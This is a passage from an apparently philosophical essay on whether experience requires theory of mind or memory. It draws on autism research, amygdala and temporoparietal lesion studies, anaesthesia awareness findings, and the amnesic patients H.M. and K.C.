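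In 1994 Hurlburt, Happé and Frith published a study of three young men with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis psychiatrists have since merged into autism. All three had normal IQs and passed simple false-belief tasks. Robert also passed harder tasks about what one person thinks another person thinks. Nelson passed some of these and Peter passed none.

Robert soon got used to the method. At one beep he was on a train to London, trying to memorise where he had seen a suspicious car so that he could go back for its registration number. He reported an image of the car in accurate colour, about the size of a photograph, with a low wall hiding part of it. Nelson had apparently never thought about his inner experience, and his first reports were hardly believable because he was so eager to please that he answered questions about things he hadn't observed. By the fifth day he was clearly distinguishing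 what he had seen from what he had visualised. Peter never convinced the researchers that he understood the instructions. Over five sessions he recorded only what he was doing. He described one moment as "a mental picture" of a disinfectant bottle, but he had been looking at the real bottle while he unscrewed the top.

Frith and Happé explain that Peter could discuss what he was experiencing during the interviews, although Carruthers summarised his result by writing that Peter "could report no inner experience at all". Peter had drawn a chart that numbered the phases of the moon. When the interviewers interrupted him to ask about his experience at that moment, he said he was seeing an image of the chart. The real chart also showed lunar eclipses, but they were missing from his image because he couldn't remember where they went. Frith and Happé suspect that all three men, and Peter especially,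 had mental states that they could not report.

They are probably right. To describe an experience in this study, a participant has to have it, notice it, remember it long enough to write it down, and find words for it. The participant also has to realise that the researchers want to know about the experience and not about the bottle. A failure at any of these stages leaves the same gap in the notes. Nelson's progress makes a misunderstanding the most likely explanation. He surely had experiences before the fifth day of the study, but he had not yet learned what the questions meant.

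Frith and Happé mention an autistic girl with acute appendicitis who had not complained of pain and did not report anything wrong when asked how she felt. She may have felt nothing, or she may have been in pain without connecting it to the question. Frith and Happé suggest that some autistic people feel pain as others do, but without the misery that comes from reflecting on it. We can't tell from one anecdote which explanation is right, but it would be reckless to assume that she felt no pain because she didn't report any.

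Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, draws a similar distinction between having access to a belief and knowing that one has it. He cites a 1996 study by Scott and colleagues, in which most of the autistic children failed the Sally-Anne task. The same children did as well as the comparison groups on reasoning problems, such as working out that if X is bigger than Y and Y is bigger than Z, then X is bigger than Z, and they justified their answers equally well. Their beliefs were therefore available for reasoning and speech, even though the children seemed not to understand what a belief is. This is evidence of access in Block's sense, but of experience only if global workspace theory is right.

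### The present standing of the mind-blindness account

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) points out in *Autistic people are not mind blind* that one in five of the autistic children passed even in the original 1985 study. In some later studies most autistic participants passed, and in others they did about as well as non-autistic participants.

One reason for the variation is that the tasks depend heavily on language. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) cites research in which vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation in false-belief scores. In studies comparing autistic with non-autistic people, vocabulary predicted the scores better than autism did. Deaf children, blind children and children with language impairments are also more likely to fail the tasks, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that they have experiences.

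Several early findings have also failed to replicate. In one experiment that required little language, Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked children to arrange pictures to tell a story. Autistic children did much worse than others on stories that depended on what a character believed, such as one about a girl whose teddy bear disappears while she is smelling a flower. The gap was about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large. Four other teams repeated the experiment, and their combined results showed a gap of only 0.04 standard deviations.

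On Strange Stories, a harder test in which people explain why characters say things they don't literally mean, the gap fell from 1.7 to 0.23. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count this as another failure because their 99.9 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. The more usual 95 per cent interval would exclude zero, so their figures are consistent with a small average difference. They have stronger evidence that the tests don't measure a single ability. Across 27 samples, scores on Strange Stories barely correlated (0.09) with scores on a test of judging people's states of mind from photographs of their eyes.

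LaCroix describes studies in which non-autistic people were just as poor at interpreting autistic people's expressions as autistic people were at interpreting theirs. The sociologist Damian Milton called this the "double empathy problem" in 2012. He proposed that conversations between autistic and non-autistic people go wrong because each finds the other's way of communicating unfamiliar, so the fault does not lie with only one of them.

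Researchers still disagree about how much of the original account is correct. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2026), LaCroix calls the research pseudoscience and objects that when autistic people passed a test, defenders of the account devised a harder one or broadened the definition of theory of mind. Baron-Cohen, Leslie, Frith and thirteen colleagues replied in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'* (2026) that he ignores a large number of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Specific Brain Activity During Theory of Mind Tasks in Autistic Individuals* (2026), a meta-analysis of brain scans, also refers to numerous studies in which autistic and non-autistic people performed differently. Long, Catmur and Bird took an intermediate position in 2025. According to *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, a summary by the London research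 centre CRAE, they think that no existing account fully explains the differences, but that saying autistic people lack theory of mind is an oversimplification.

Researchers now disagree about the size and causes of an average difference in theory of mind between autistic and non-autistic people. Even Baron-Cohen and his colleagues claim only that autistic people have, on average, "degrees of disability". The first step of the argument from a clinical case requires a person who lacks theory of mind altogether, so autism does not supply it.

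### Autistic people's accounts of their senses

The second step, that the person has experiences, is easy to establish for autistic people who have written about their lives. Frith and Happé quote several of them. While growing up, Gunilla Gerland had an almost constant shudder down her spine, which she compares to cold steel. When she had to touch jewellery, she heard a sharp metallic whistling and her stomach turned over. Donna Williams describes how her attention wandered to every reflection of light and colour, which she used to love. Temple Grandin remembers letting sand run through her hands at the beach and studying how it flowed. These descriptions are detailed, and some are so unlike what most people report that the writers can hardly have copied them from others.

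Gerland also describes not feeling pain. A boy once rubbed gravelly snow in her face, and she didn't know she was covered in bleeding scratches until she looked in a mirror at home. Later she became almost completely insensitive to pain, but if she knew she was injured, she could sense "a non-pain" spreading from the injury. Her account is much better evidence of missing pain than the silence of the girl with appendicitis, because Gerland could tell that something was there and that it didn't hurt.

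Carruthers expected autistic people's inner lives to seem chaotic and fragmentary, because he thought that theory of mind normally helps us to classify our sensations. Some autistic people report disordered sensations, but they still experience them, and Gerland's descriptions are very precise. Several autistic writers report overwhelming sensations, which counts against the idea that experience becomes fainter the more difficulty a person has reading other minds. These reports are compatible with a theory that experience requires only a minimum of theory of mind, since all of these writers have at least that much.

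Gerland's childhood memories come a little closer to a test. She was baffled when people said they had seen her doing something in another room, because the idea that they had been there seemed as crazy to her as chairs and tables following her around. She apparently had intense sensations in the same years that she had a poor grasp of what other people could see. But Frith and Happé warn that everyone reconstructs early memories, and that these writers would certainly pass false-belief tasks as adults. Gerland also remembers being hurt when people claimed to know things about her that she thought they couldn't know, and being hurt by this requires some idea of what knowing is.

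### Theory of mind after brain injury

Some people read other minds normally until an injury damages the ability. Several of the best-studied cases involve the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that helps to process emotion. *Acquired theory of mind impairments in individuals with bilateral amygdala lesions* (Stone, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2003) describes tests of two people with damage to both amygdalae. D.R., a 53-year-old woman, had had surgery for epilepsy, and S.E., a 67-year-old man, had had a brain infection at 55.

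One test consisted of ten stories about tactless remarks. In one of them, Jeanette accidentally smashes a crystal bowl that she had given Anne as a wedding present. Anne, who has forgotten who gave it to her, tells Jeanette not to worry because she never liked it. Participants had to say whether anyone had said something awkward, who it was, why they shouldn't have said it and why they did. Healthy people of similar age averaged 35.5 out of 40, while S.E. scored 30 and D.R. scored 20. D.R. missed the tactless remark in four stories. S.E. noticed nine of the ten, but in several he failed to see that anyone's feelings would be hurt. Both answered nine of the ten questions about the plots correctly, so they had followed the stories. In the test with photographs of eyes, D.R. scored 17 out of 25 and S.E. 16, compared with an average of 19.8.

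Both patients had full visual fields and did well on tests of basic vision. D.R. talked happily, and she and her husband both said she was rarely upset. Her good mood may have been an effect of the injury, since the amygdala is involved in fear and distress. If so, the damage had changed what she felt as well as what she understood, but either way she still had feelings.

In *The impact of early and late damage to the human amygdala*, Shaw, Lawrence and colleagues tested larger groups: 15 people whose damage probably dated from before birth or early childhood, and 11 who had acquired it as adults, mostly through epilepsy surgery. Nobody in either group made a mistake on the simple false-belief questions. On Strange Stories, the people with early damage averaged 78 per cent, those with late damage 90 per cent and healthy people 96 per cent. Overall, the late group did not do significantly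 worse than patients whose injuries had spared the amygdala. This is hard to reconcile with the results for D.R. and S.E., but the difference may be because Shaw's patients had damage on only one side. The early group does not provide a test of whether experience can develop without theory of mind, because these people had developed enough of it to pass the basic tasks.

A more striking failure followed damage to the left temporoparietal junction. Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, showed videos to two women with this damage, I.M. and K.V., aged 43 and 60. In the videos, a man hides a green object in one of two boxes while a woman watches, and the viewer, who can't see which box he uses, has to find it. The woman leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she returns and marks the box where she thinks the object is. She is wrong,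 so the viewer should choose the other box. I.M. and K.V. did so in none of 12 trials. In a similar task, the researchers drew attention to the woman by asking which box she would open first, and I.M. scored 11 out of 12 and K.V. scored 12. Both also had perfect scores when asked directly what someone thought.

The two women could therefore reason about beliefs but didn't do so unless someone prompted them. Both rated their own empathy as normal and described healthy relationships, though when questioned further they said they now misunderstood people more often when something was only implied. There is plenty of ordinary evidence that they had experiences. I.M. had first seen a neurologist about headaches and neck pain, and both women complained of fatigue after their brain damage. They also followed the videos closely enough to do well on the control trials. The damage was partly in the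 region where Graziano looks for the brain's model of attention, but it was too limited to test his theory seriously.

Damage to the frontal lobes has had varied effects. Biervoye and colleagues cite a patient with extensive damage to the middle of the frontal lobes who performed normally on theory-of-mind tasks. They also cite a patient with damage to the right frontal lobe who had the opposite problem to I.M. and K.V. This patient had difficulty setting aside their own knowledge when working out what someone else believed. So far, injuries to different regions have impaired different parts of theory of mind.

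Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia may come closer to a general loss of theory of mind. In this disease the frontal and temporal lobes degenerate, and the first signs are often tactlessness and indifference to other people's feelings. Stone and colleagues mention a study of 19 patients with frontotemporal dementia, in which those who scored poorly on the stories about tactless remarks also tended to score poorly on false-belief tasks. The disease can therefore impair basic theory of mind as well as its subtler uses. But patients also often lose insight into how they have changed, and as the disease spreads, many lose much of their language and reasoning. A patient who has lost theory of mind may therefore no longer be able to report reliably what she feels.

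### The missing complete case

The argument from a clinical case works for these patients, but its conclusions are modest. D.R. still had experiences after losing some of her ability to recognise when a remark would hurt someone, so experience does not require that ability to be intact. The cases of I.M. and K.V. show that it also does not require keeping track of beliefs without prompting. Carruthers's theory of 2000 requires neither, only that a person be able to distinguish how things are from how they seem. Someone who can say that the woman in the video will open the wrong box probably has this ability. Peter also passed simple false-belief tasks, so he would not have been a clear example of a person without theory of mind even if he had reported nothing in the interviews.

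People who fail even the simple tasks, like most of the children in Scott's study, are the most relevant for testing Carruthers's theory. But failing a task is weak evidence that someone has no theory of mind at all. A child may have misunderstood the question, or may keep track of other people's mental states in ways the task doesn't measure. I.M. and K.V., for example, would have seemed to have no grasp of false beliefs if the researchers had given them only the first video task.

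Nobody in these studies is known to lack theory of mind as completely as the imaginary Agnes, and there may be no recorded case of such a person.

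## Kinds of memory, and theories that tie experience to remembering

Amnesia should be a better test than any known loss of theory of mind, because some people lose nearly all memory of the events of their lives. But "memory" covers several abilities. A brain injury can destroy one while sparing another, and theorists who tie experience to memory have different ones in mind. Holding on to the last second of a sound is very different from reliving a holiday, so a reason to think experience needs one may not be a reason to think it needs the other.

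### Hearing a melody

When someone plays the first three notes of "Three Blind Mice", each lower than the one before, you hear the third note as completing a descent, although the first two have stopped. You hear it this way because you are still aware of the earlier notes as having just gone by. The philosopher Edmund Husserl, who discussed melodies in his 1905 lectures on time, called this awareness retention. If you had lost every trace of the earlier notes, you would hear only the third, and if they still seemed to be sounding along with it, you would hear a chord.

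Retention reaches back a few seconds at most. Husserl counted it as part of hearing a tune, not as a way of returning to something already heard. To recall the tune tomorrow, you will have to run through it again, and you can pause or skip to the end, which you can't do with notes still held in retention.

If you keep the three notes in mind so that you can sing them back, you are using working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time and lets you manipulate it. Knowing that "Three Blind Mice" is a nursery rhyme is semantic memory, or memory for facts. Remembering the afternoon your grandmother taught it to you, and seeming to be back in her kitchen, is episodic memory. A pianist who plays the tune also uses procedural memory, or memory for skills. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving point out in *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory* (1997) that a skill such as balancing on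 a bicycle is neither true nor false, whereas people can be wrong about both facts and past events.

A listener who will forget the whole concert within ten minutes of leaving can still hear the melody while the orchestra plays it, as long as she has the earlier notes in mind when the next ones arrive. Without this retention, she would hear unconnected sounds, and she could not follow a spoken sentence or see that the conductor's arm was moving. The case that retention is constitutively necessary for experience is therefore much stronger than the case for episodic memory.

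Even that claim can be disputed. The listener without retention would still hear something, so the example shows that hearing a melody requires retention, not that every experience does. A follower of Husserl can answer that even a single note lasts for a while and has to be heard as continuing. Other philosophers deny that retention is a kind of memory. On their view, one experience can last a second or so and include all three notes, so the listener doesn't need to retain any of them.

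Experience might also require working memory, as Carruthers's later theory holds. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people grids of letters, such as three rows of four. They usually said that they had seen all or nearly all of the letters, but they could name only three or four. But when a cue after the display indicated one row, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Block takes this to mean that people experience more than working memory can hold. Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, reply that the whole grid was present only in unconscious processing, and that people became conscious of a row when the cue drew their attention to it. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the experiment can't show which is correct. It does show that the brain briefly keeps more than people can report, whether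 or not they experience it.

### Tulving's three kinds of awareness

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, explains that Tulving first defined the two by what they store and how they process it. Someone might learn that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela while drinking coffee in a café there. Semantic memory stores the fact, and episodic memory stores the visit to the café.

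In 1985 Tulving added that each kind of memory has its own kind of awareness. A woman who remembers her wedding, and seems to be standing in the church again, has autonoetic ("self-knowing") consciousness. If she only knows where and when she married, as she might know the date of a battle, her awareness is noetic ("knowing"). Tulving linked procedural memory to anoetic ("not-knowing") consciousness, which she has when she steers a bicycle round a pothole, responding to her surroundings without calling any fact or event to mind.

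Tulving developed these ideas partly through conversations with the amnesic patient K.C., whom he called N.N. in the 1985 paper. K.C. had difficulty imagining his future as well as remembering his past. According to *The history of episodic memory*, this led Tulving to think that healthy people have a general capacity for "mental time travel", which K.C. had lost. Tulving described K.C. as lacking autonoetic consciousness but apparently keeping the noetic and anoetic kinds.

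On Tulving's scheme, a person can lose autonoetic consciousness and still be conscious, just as a person can lose colour vision and still see. A neurologist who writes that a patient "lacks autonoetic consciousness" means that the patient can't relive the past or imagine living through the future, though he may still enjoy his lunch as he eats it.

Tulving defined anoetic consciousness by what it lacks, which leaves open whether it involves any experience. Vandekerckhove, Bulnes and Panksepp (2014), in *The Emergence of Primary Anoetic Consciousness in Episodic Memory*, argue that it is the most basic form of experience, made up of sensations, bodily needs such as hunger, and raw emotions. They cite experiments in which electrical stimulation of regions deep in the brain produced emotional behaviour in animals, which treated the stimulation as a reward or a punishment. People commonly report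 a change in how they feel when doctors stimulate similar regions. These findings are reasonable evidence that the regions contribute to emotion, but weaker evidence that anoetic consciousness can exist alone, because the people who reported the feelings also had working knowledge of the world.

De Brigard doubts that autonoetic consciousness is a well-defined thing that a person can lose. Tulving thought he could measure it. He gave people a long list of pairs such as "musical instrument" and "violin", then asked them to recall the second word of each pair, first without help, then with the category as a cue, and finally with the category and the first letter. For each word, they said whether they remembered seeing it in the list or just knew it had been there. "Remember" answers were more common when people recalled words without help, which Tulving took as a sign of autonoetic consciousness.

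De Brigard cites a 2020 study by Umanath and Coane, who found that ordinary people do not use "remember" and "know" in this way. Only experts on memory came close, presumably because they had read Tulving. In a 2024 study by Zaman and colleagues, people's answers to the remember/know questions did not correspond to their ratings of how far they seemed to re-experience an event or travel back in time. These results are a good reason to distrust the test, but they do not support the idea that people who fail it lack ordinary experience.

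### Remembered scenes that seem to belong to someone else

Tulving held that there is no episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness. The psychologist Stanley Klein disagrees. In *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations occurring at retrieval* (2013), he proposes that what the brain stores is neither episodic nor semantic. On his account, a retrieved scene becomes an episodic memory only if a separate process adds the feeling of having lived through it. If so, a person could lose that feeling through injury and still recall the scene.

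Klein's main evidence is R.B., a 43-year-old man who was cycling when a car hit him. At first he had trouble with attention, language and memory, but these problems cleared up, and he had stopped taking painkillers by the time Klein tested him. He could recall scenes from his past whenever he wanted, such as a childhood trip to the beach in New London and an evening with friends in a study lounge at MIT. The scenes were clear, but they did not feel like his own. Remembering the beach was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He worked out that he must have been there because the scenes fitted with everything else he knew about his life.

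R.B.'s memories of events after the accident felt normal to him. The older ones began to feel like his again one at a time, in no order he could see, so he might own one memory but not a related one. After about eight months they all seemed to be his, including the evening in the study lounge. Klein argues that R.B. had regained the feeling of having been there, and that the stored scene itself can't have changed, since he had been able to describe it all along.

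R.B.'s descriptions, however articulate, come from one man and are weak evidence for a theory of how memory works. Other people confirmed that the events had happened, but that shows only that his memories were accurate, not what it was like for him to have them. Klein admits that R.B. might have been piecing the scenes together from facts, although he thinks this explanation is less simple. De Brigard, who agrees with Klein's conclusion, warns that he knows of no published clinical assessment of R.B.

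De Brigard therefore turns to other cases for support. M.L., a 36-year-old man with a severe head injury, said he felt distant from events that had happened since his recovery. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, rate their memories low in vividness and emotion but show little or no impairment on tests of accuracy. A defender of Tulving can say that all these people are using semantic memory. De Brigard replies that semantic memory would then have to cover particular events at particular times and places, which is what Tulving introduced episodic memory to explain.

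Tulving criticized psychologists for taking it for granted that what people know, do and experience always match, as Schwartz and Cleary (2025) describe in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*. People can retrieve information without any experience of remembering, and they can also feel as if they are remembering when they have retrieved nothing.

If Klein and De Brigard are right, autonoetic consciousness is not necessary even for remembering an event, so it would be surprising if toothache required it. R.B., for example, was in enough pain in hospital to need morphine when his childhood already seemed to be someone else's. But his case does not show that experience is possible without any episodic memory, because he could still recall scenes from his past and formed normal memories of new events.

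### Perception as a kind of memory

Andrew Budson, a neurologist, Kenneth Richman, a philosopher, and Elizabeth Kensinger, a psychologist, connect experience and memory much more closely. They start with evidence that experience lags behind events. In one illusion, an experimenter taps a person's arm five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder, at equal intervals. The person feels the taps hop up the arm, including at places nobody touched. The brain could not have placed a tap between the wrist and the elbow until the first tap near the elbow arrived, so it must have assigned the earlier taps their apparent positions after they happened. Similarly, if a red disc appears for 40 milliseconds and a green one replaces it for another 40, people see a single yellow disc.

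In the 1970s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that people felt a tingle only after about half a second of stimulation to the brain's touch area. Budson and his colleagues suggest that much of experience may lag by about this long. Experience would then be too slow to guide many of the things people do. A professional baseball player, for example, has to decide whether to swing within about an eighth of a second of the ball leaving the pitcher's hand.

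They infer that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, where a short delay does no harm, rather than to control actions as they happen. In their view, it originally bound the sights, sounds and feelings of a moment into a record that the brain could store, replay and recombine. Someone who remembered finding berries by a cave, and also being chased by a bear near it, could imagine what might happen on the next trip. Reasoning, problem-solving and language came later and used the same ability.

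Budson and colleagues argue that if consciousness belongs to a memory system, then perceiving is a kind of remembering. On their account, when you see a dog, your senses register it, and about half a second later you experience a memory of what they registered. The brain dates this memory back to the right time, so you do not notice the delay. Budson and colleagues think unconscious processes also make decisions and act on them, and you then remember having decided, although conscious thought can supply information for the next decision.

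Finally, they group sensory, working, semantic and episodic memory into one "conscious memory system". This system depends mainly on the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and they think each region supports its own part of experience, such as sight or awareness of the body. They admit that none of this explains why brain activity should feel like anything.

The illusions show that the brain holds signals briefly while it works out what happened. But a store that lasts half a second is far more like retention than like a memory of last summer. Grouping both in one system does not make evidence about taps on the arm evidence about episodic memory. The half-second figure is also uncertain, because Libet obtained it by stimulating the brain directly, and Budson and his colleagues say only that it may apply to other experiences.

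The theory also implies that working and episodic memory are never unconscious. In a 2017 experiment by Trübutschek and colleagues, people had to say where a target had appeared shortly before. They did better than chance even when they said they had not seen it, and recordings of brain activity suggested that this was not just because they had glimpsed it. Budson and his colleagues answer that "working memory" may be the wrong name for this ability. That reply is weak, because if only conscious memories count as working memory, no experiment could find unconscious working memory.

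Budson has since developed the theory with Hinze Hogendoorn, a neuroscientist, and Donna Rose Addis, a psychologist, in a 2026 paper. Hogendoorn had argued in *Blurred Lines* (2023), a commentary on the original theory, that treating consciousness as an extension of memory helps explain the puzzling timing of experience. Nerve signals take time to travel, so experience lags behind the world unless the brain makes up for the delay. Addis had proposed that remembering, imagining and perceiving all come from one process, in which the brain simulates an event.

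The Brighter Side of News' *Memory shapes your conscious experience of the past, present and future* outlines the combined account. As you watch a friend cross the road, your general knowledge of roads and people structures the scene, and the hippocampus helps bind the details together. The brain predicts what will come next and updates the scene when new signals arrive, sometimes changing what seems to have happened a moment ago. You experience the resulting scene, which later becomes your memory of the event. When you remember or imagine a friend crossing a road, the same process fills in the scene with details from past events.

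In this version, memory helps create an experience as well as record it. This also makes the theory easier to test. If the hippocampus helps build each scene as it happens, people who have lost the use of it should differ from others in both what they experience at the time and what they remember later.

### What damage to the hippocampus leaves intact

Budson and his colleagues already concede in the original paper that ordinary consciousness "does not appear to be disrupted by damage to the hippocampus", and that people with such damage can have many conscious perceptions. This is a large exception for a theory that consciousness began as part of episodic memory, since episodic memory depends on the hippocampus.

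Budson and his colleagues limit the concession by noting that people with hippocampal damage typically can't see subtle differences between similar scenes, find it harder to imagine the future, and can't update their sense of who they are. They count imagining the future and updating the sense of self as important aspects of consciousness. Those abilities matter to a person's life, but someone who lacks them may still feel heat. The difficulty with scenes is more relevant because it affects perception, but a person who can't tell two similar rooms apart still sees them.

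Budson and his colleagues also speculate that consciousness would not be normal in someone who had never had a working hippocampus. They offer no case to support this claim about development. They acknowledge that people such as Jon, whose hippocampi were badly damaged around birth, show no obvious impairment of consciousness, but these people kept part of the hippocampus.

The psychologist Christopher Madan regards the point about amnesia as uncontroversial. In *Memory and Consciousness*, a commentary on the theory, Madan (2023) argues that people are usually conscious of remembering when they use episodic memory, that they can be conscious without episodic memory, and that they can use episodic memory without being conscious of remembering. He expects disagreement only about the last claim. To defend it, he suggests defining episodic memory as memory for what happened, where and when, whether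 or not the person relives it. He also distinguishes the capacity to be conscious from what a person is conscious of at a given moment. Someone who loses episodic memory can no longer be conscious of memories of past events, but keeps the capacity to be conscious.

Some theorists make experience depend more directly on the hippocampus. Faw proposes, in *Neurotypical subjective experience is caused by a hippocampal simulation*, that typical experience is an episodic memory that the hippocampus and nearby structures have just produced. If so, a person who lost these structures on both sides of the brain would have no experience of the usual kind. That is very hard to believe, because some patients with severe amnesia chat, complain and ask for a drink.

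Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment'*, suggest a more modest role for memory. They describe three patients with severe amnesia who kept feeling that they had just woken up. The patients were awake and could describe what was around them, so Servais and colleagues conclude that consciousness was intact. Drawing on the memory theory, they propose that if the brain can't connect one moment to those just before it, each moment may seem like a new beginning. They present this as a hypothesis because many people with severe amnesia never report such awakenings.

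Several of the memory theory's claims about how experience depends on memory could still be true. Consciousness may have evolved along with episodic memory. Experience may need the very brief stores that hold a sound or a touch while the brain interprets it. It may also share much of the cortex with long-term memory, and memory may help each moment feel like a continuation of the last. All of these claims are compatible with a man tasting his breakfast and forgetting it minutes later.

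Budson and his colleagues are less careful about delirium, a state of severe confusion that often accompanies infections in older people. They suggest that delirious patients who run about, undress or eat are not consciously aware of doing so, which would explain why they form no memories of it. But many patients do remember being delirious. In a study published in 2002, William Breitbart and colleagues interviewed cancer patients who had recovered from delirium. About half could recall it, and many had found it very distressing. The other half may have been just as frightened and forgotten it.

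### Experiences that nobody remembers

A person may have had an experience even if they have no memory of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in a 1978 paper on pain. In the 1940s, some doctors operated on patients who had received only curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles without dulling pain. The patients lay still, and afterwards they complained that they had felt everything. Dennett imagines that the doctors add a second drug, which has no effect during the operation but later erases all memory of it. The patients would then be content and sincerely say that they had felt nothing.

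Hardly anyone would agree to have an operation on these terms. The patients would be in agony during the surgery and would know it, and Dennett accepts that most people's intuitions count against the mixture. Suppose two patients have the same operation at noon with curare alone, and their brains are in exactly the same state until three o'clock, when the second patient takes the memory-wiping drug and the first does not. An experience can't have to leave a lasting memory in order to have occurred, because then whether the second patient was in pain at noon would depend on what she swallowed three hours later.

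A defender of the claim could weaken it to say that the brain must at least start to store a memory of an experience, even if the memory doesn't last. Midazolam, a sedative that interferes with the formation of new memories, offers a test of this version. Doctors often give it before uncomfortable procedures such as passing a camera into the stomach. Patients may wince, grumble and answer questions, yet remember none of it an hour later. It is much more plausible that they felt the discomfort but didn't store it than that they complained without feeling any.

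Dennett's paper *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976) seems to point the other way. He describes a dream in which he searched at length for a neighbour's goat. When he finally found her, she bleated, and he woke to find that the bleat was the buzz of his alarm clock. The search seemed to lead up to a noise he couldn't have known was coming. Dennett suggests that the brain might put dreams together without any experience and load them into memory, like cassettes, for the sleeper to recall on waking. People would then remember experiences that never took place.

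Dennett does not claim that dreams work this way, only that a sleeper's memory on waking can't settle whether the dream was an experience at the time, and that researchers would need a theory supported by other evidence. Some of that evidence now exists. In a 2021 study by Karen Konkoly and colleagues, people who knew that they were dreaming used eye or face movements to answer questions, including simple sums, while recordings showed that they were asleep. They answered correctly in about 18 per cent of the trials. Such dreams are unusual, but they show that at least some dreaming happens during sleep. If Dennett is right about memory, failing to remember an experience doesn't prove that it didn't occur.

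In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) Dennett defended something closer to the claim, but only for very short intervals. If a blue dot flashes and a red dot follows it nearby, people see one dot that moves and changes colour on the way. They may have experienced two still dots and had their memory of this overwritten at once, or the brain may have edited the scene before they experienced anything. Dennett argued that nothing could distinguish these possibilities, even for the person watching, and that there is therefore no fact about which is true. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't extend to a minute of surgery, because a patient who can move a hand can tell the anaesthetist what is happening while it happens.

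In 1977, Michael Tunstall described the isolated forearm technique, which anaesthetists can use to test whether a patient under anaesthesia can respond. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm, which keeps the drug out of the forearm and hand. Once the patient appears unconscious, someone asks them to squeeze a hand.

In a 2017 study, Robert Sanders and colleagues used the technique on 260 patients in several countries. Soon after the anaesthetist placed a breathing tube in the throat, 12 patients (4.6 per cent) squeezed when asked. Five of the 12 squeezed again to indicate pain. The researchers interviewed 253 of the 260 patients after surgery, and none remembered anything from the operation. In a 2023 study by Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues, 37 of 338 adults aged 18 to 40 responded (11 per cent). The rate was 13 per cent among women and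 6 per cent among men. When researchers only interview patients after surgery, about one or two in a thousand remember being awake.

To squeeze on request, a patient has to hear the words, understand them and keep them in mind long enough to act. A few of the squeezes may have been accidental, because when Lennertz and his colleagues also spoke nonsense sentences, 13 patients responded only to the command but four responded only to the nonsense. The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit has pointed out that patients rarely use the free hand to attract attention unless someone speaks to them. This is similar to blindsight. Pandit suggests that the patients may be in an unusual state in which they register what is happening without being distressed by it.

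Pandit's suggestion might be true of many who responded, but it is harder to apply to the five who indicated pain. They had to understand a question about how they felt, and they gave the answer a person in pain would give. Most likely, they were in pain and did not remember it. Their failure to remember is weak evidence against this, because common anaesthetics prevent people from forming memories at lower doses than it takes to stop them responding.

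## What people with severe amnesia experience

The surgical patients in Sanders's study forgot an hour or so. People with severe amnesia forget almost everything that happens to them, often for decades, but they are awake and can talk, so doctors can ask them about an experience while they are having it. They usually have both anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories, and retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the injury.

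### H.M.

In 1953, when Henry Molaison was 27, a surgeon removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes to stop epileptic seizures that drugs had failed to control. Researchers called him H.M. to protect his privacy. *The Hippocampus, Memory, and Consciousness*, by the neuroscientist Bradley Postle (2009), describes scans from decades later, which showed that the surgeon had removed most of the amygdala and the front half of the hippocampus on each side, along with nearby cortex. About two centimetres of shrunken hippocampus remained on each side.

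H.M. formed very few lasting memories after the operation. Between 1974 and 2000, researchers repeatedly showed him photographs of famous people. He never identified more than a fifth of those from the 1950s onwards, but for people from the 1930s and 1940s he scored between 50 and 75 per cent, which was better than the average for healthy people of his age. He also told stories from his youth. During one car ride, he repeatedly told a story about a train journey to visit an aunt in Florida because he forgot that he had already told it.

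On that ride, H.M. and two young researchers each chose a colour and counted the oncoming cars that matched it. H.M. chose white, joined a debate about whether a teal car was blue or green, and won by reaching 20 first, with a chuckle and a satisfied smile. A few minutes later one of the researchers asked what he was thinking about, and he said his count had reached 36. After they had talked about other things for a while, the driver asked what game they had been playing. H.M. had no idea, even after the driver listed the three colours. He had kept the count in working memory for several minutes but could not recover it once the conversation had displaced it.

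H.M. sometimes described his condition. "At this moment everything looks clear to me," he said, but he wondered what had happened just before and whether he had done or said something wrong. He said it was "like waking from a dream" and that "every day is alone, in itself". Someone who has just woken from a dream is awake, and H.M. did not say he had been unconscious until then. He once told a researcher that his operation had caused "the loss of memory, but not of reality".

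In 1973 Richards tested H.M.'s sense of time by asking him to reproduce intervals of different lengths. H.M. performed normally on intervals under 20 seconds but was badly wrong on longer ones. Richards extrapolated that an hour felt to H.M. like three minutes and a year like three hours. Postle suggests that H.M.'s present may therefore have been as thin as a knife-edge. The results don't support this, because hearing a melody requires remembering its notes for a few seconds at most, and H.M. judged time normally over much longer periods. He more likely experienced the present much as other people do and misjudged only longer stretches of time.

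### K.C.

K.C. (Kent Cochrane) lost more of his past than H.M. did. In October 1981, when he was 30, his motorcycle left the road as he was riding home from work. He was unconscious for three days, and surgeons removed a blood clot that was pressing on his brain. He died in 2014. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reports that his brain had widespread damage, including a severe loss of neurons in both hippocampi, although some areas had survived, particularly towards the back of the right hippocampus.

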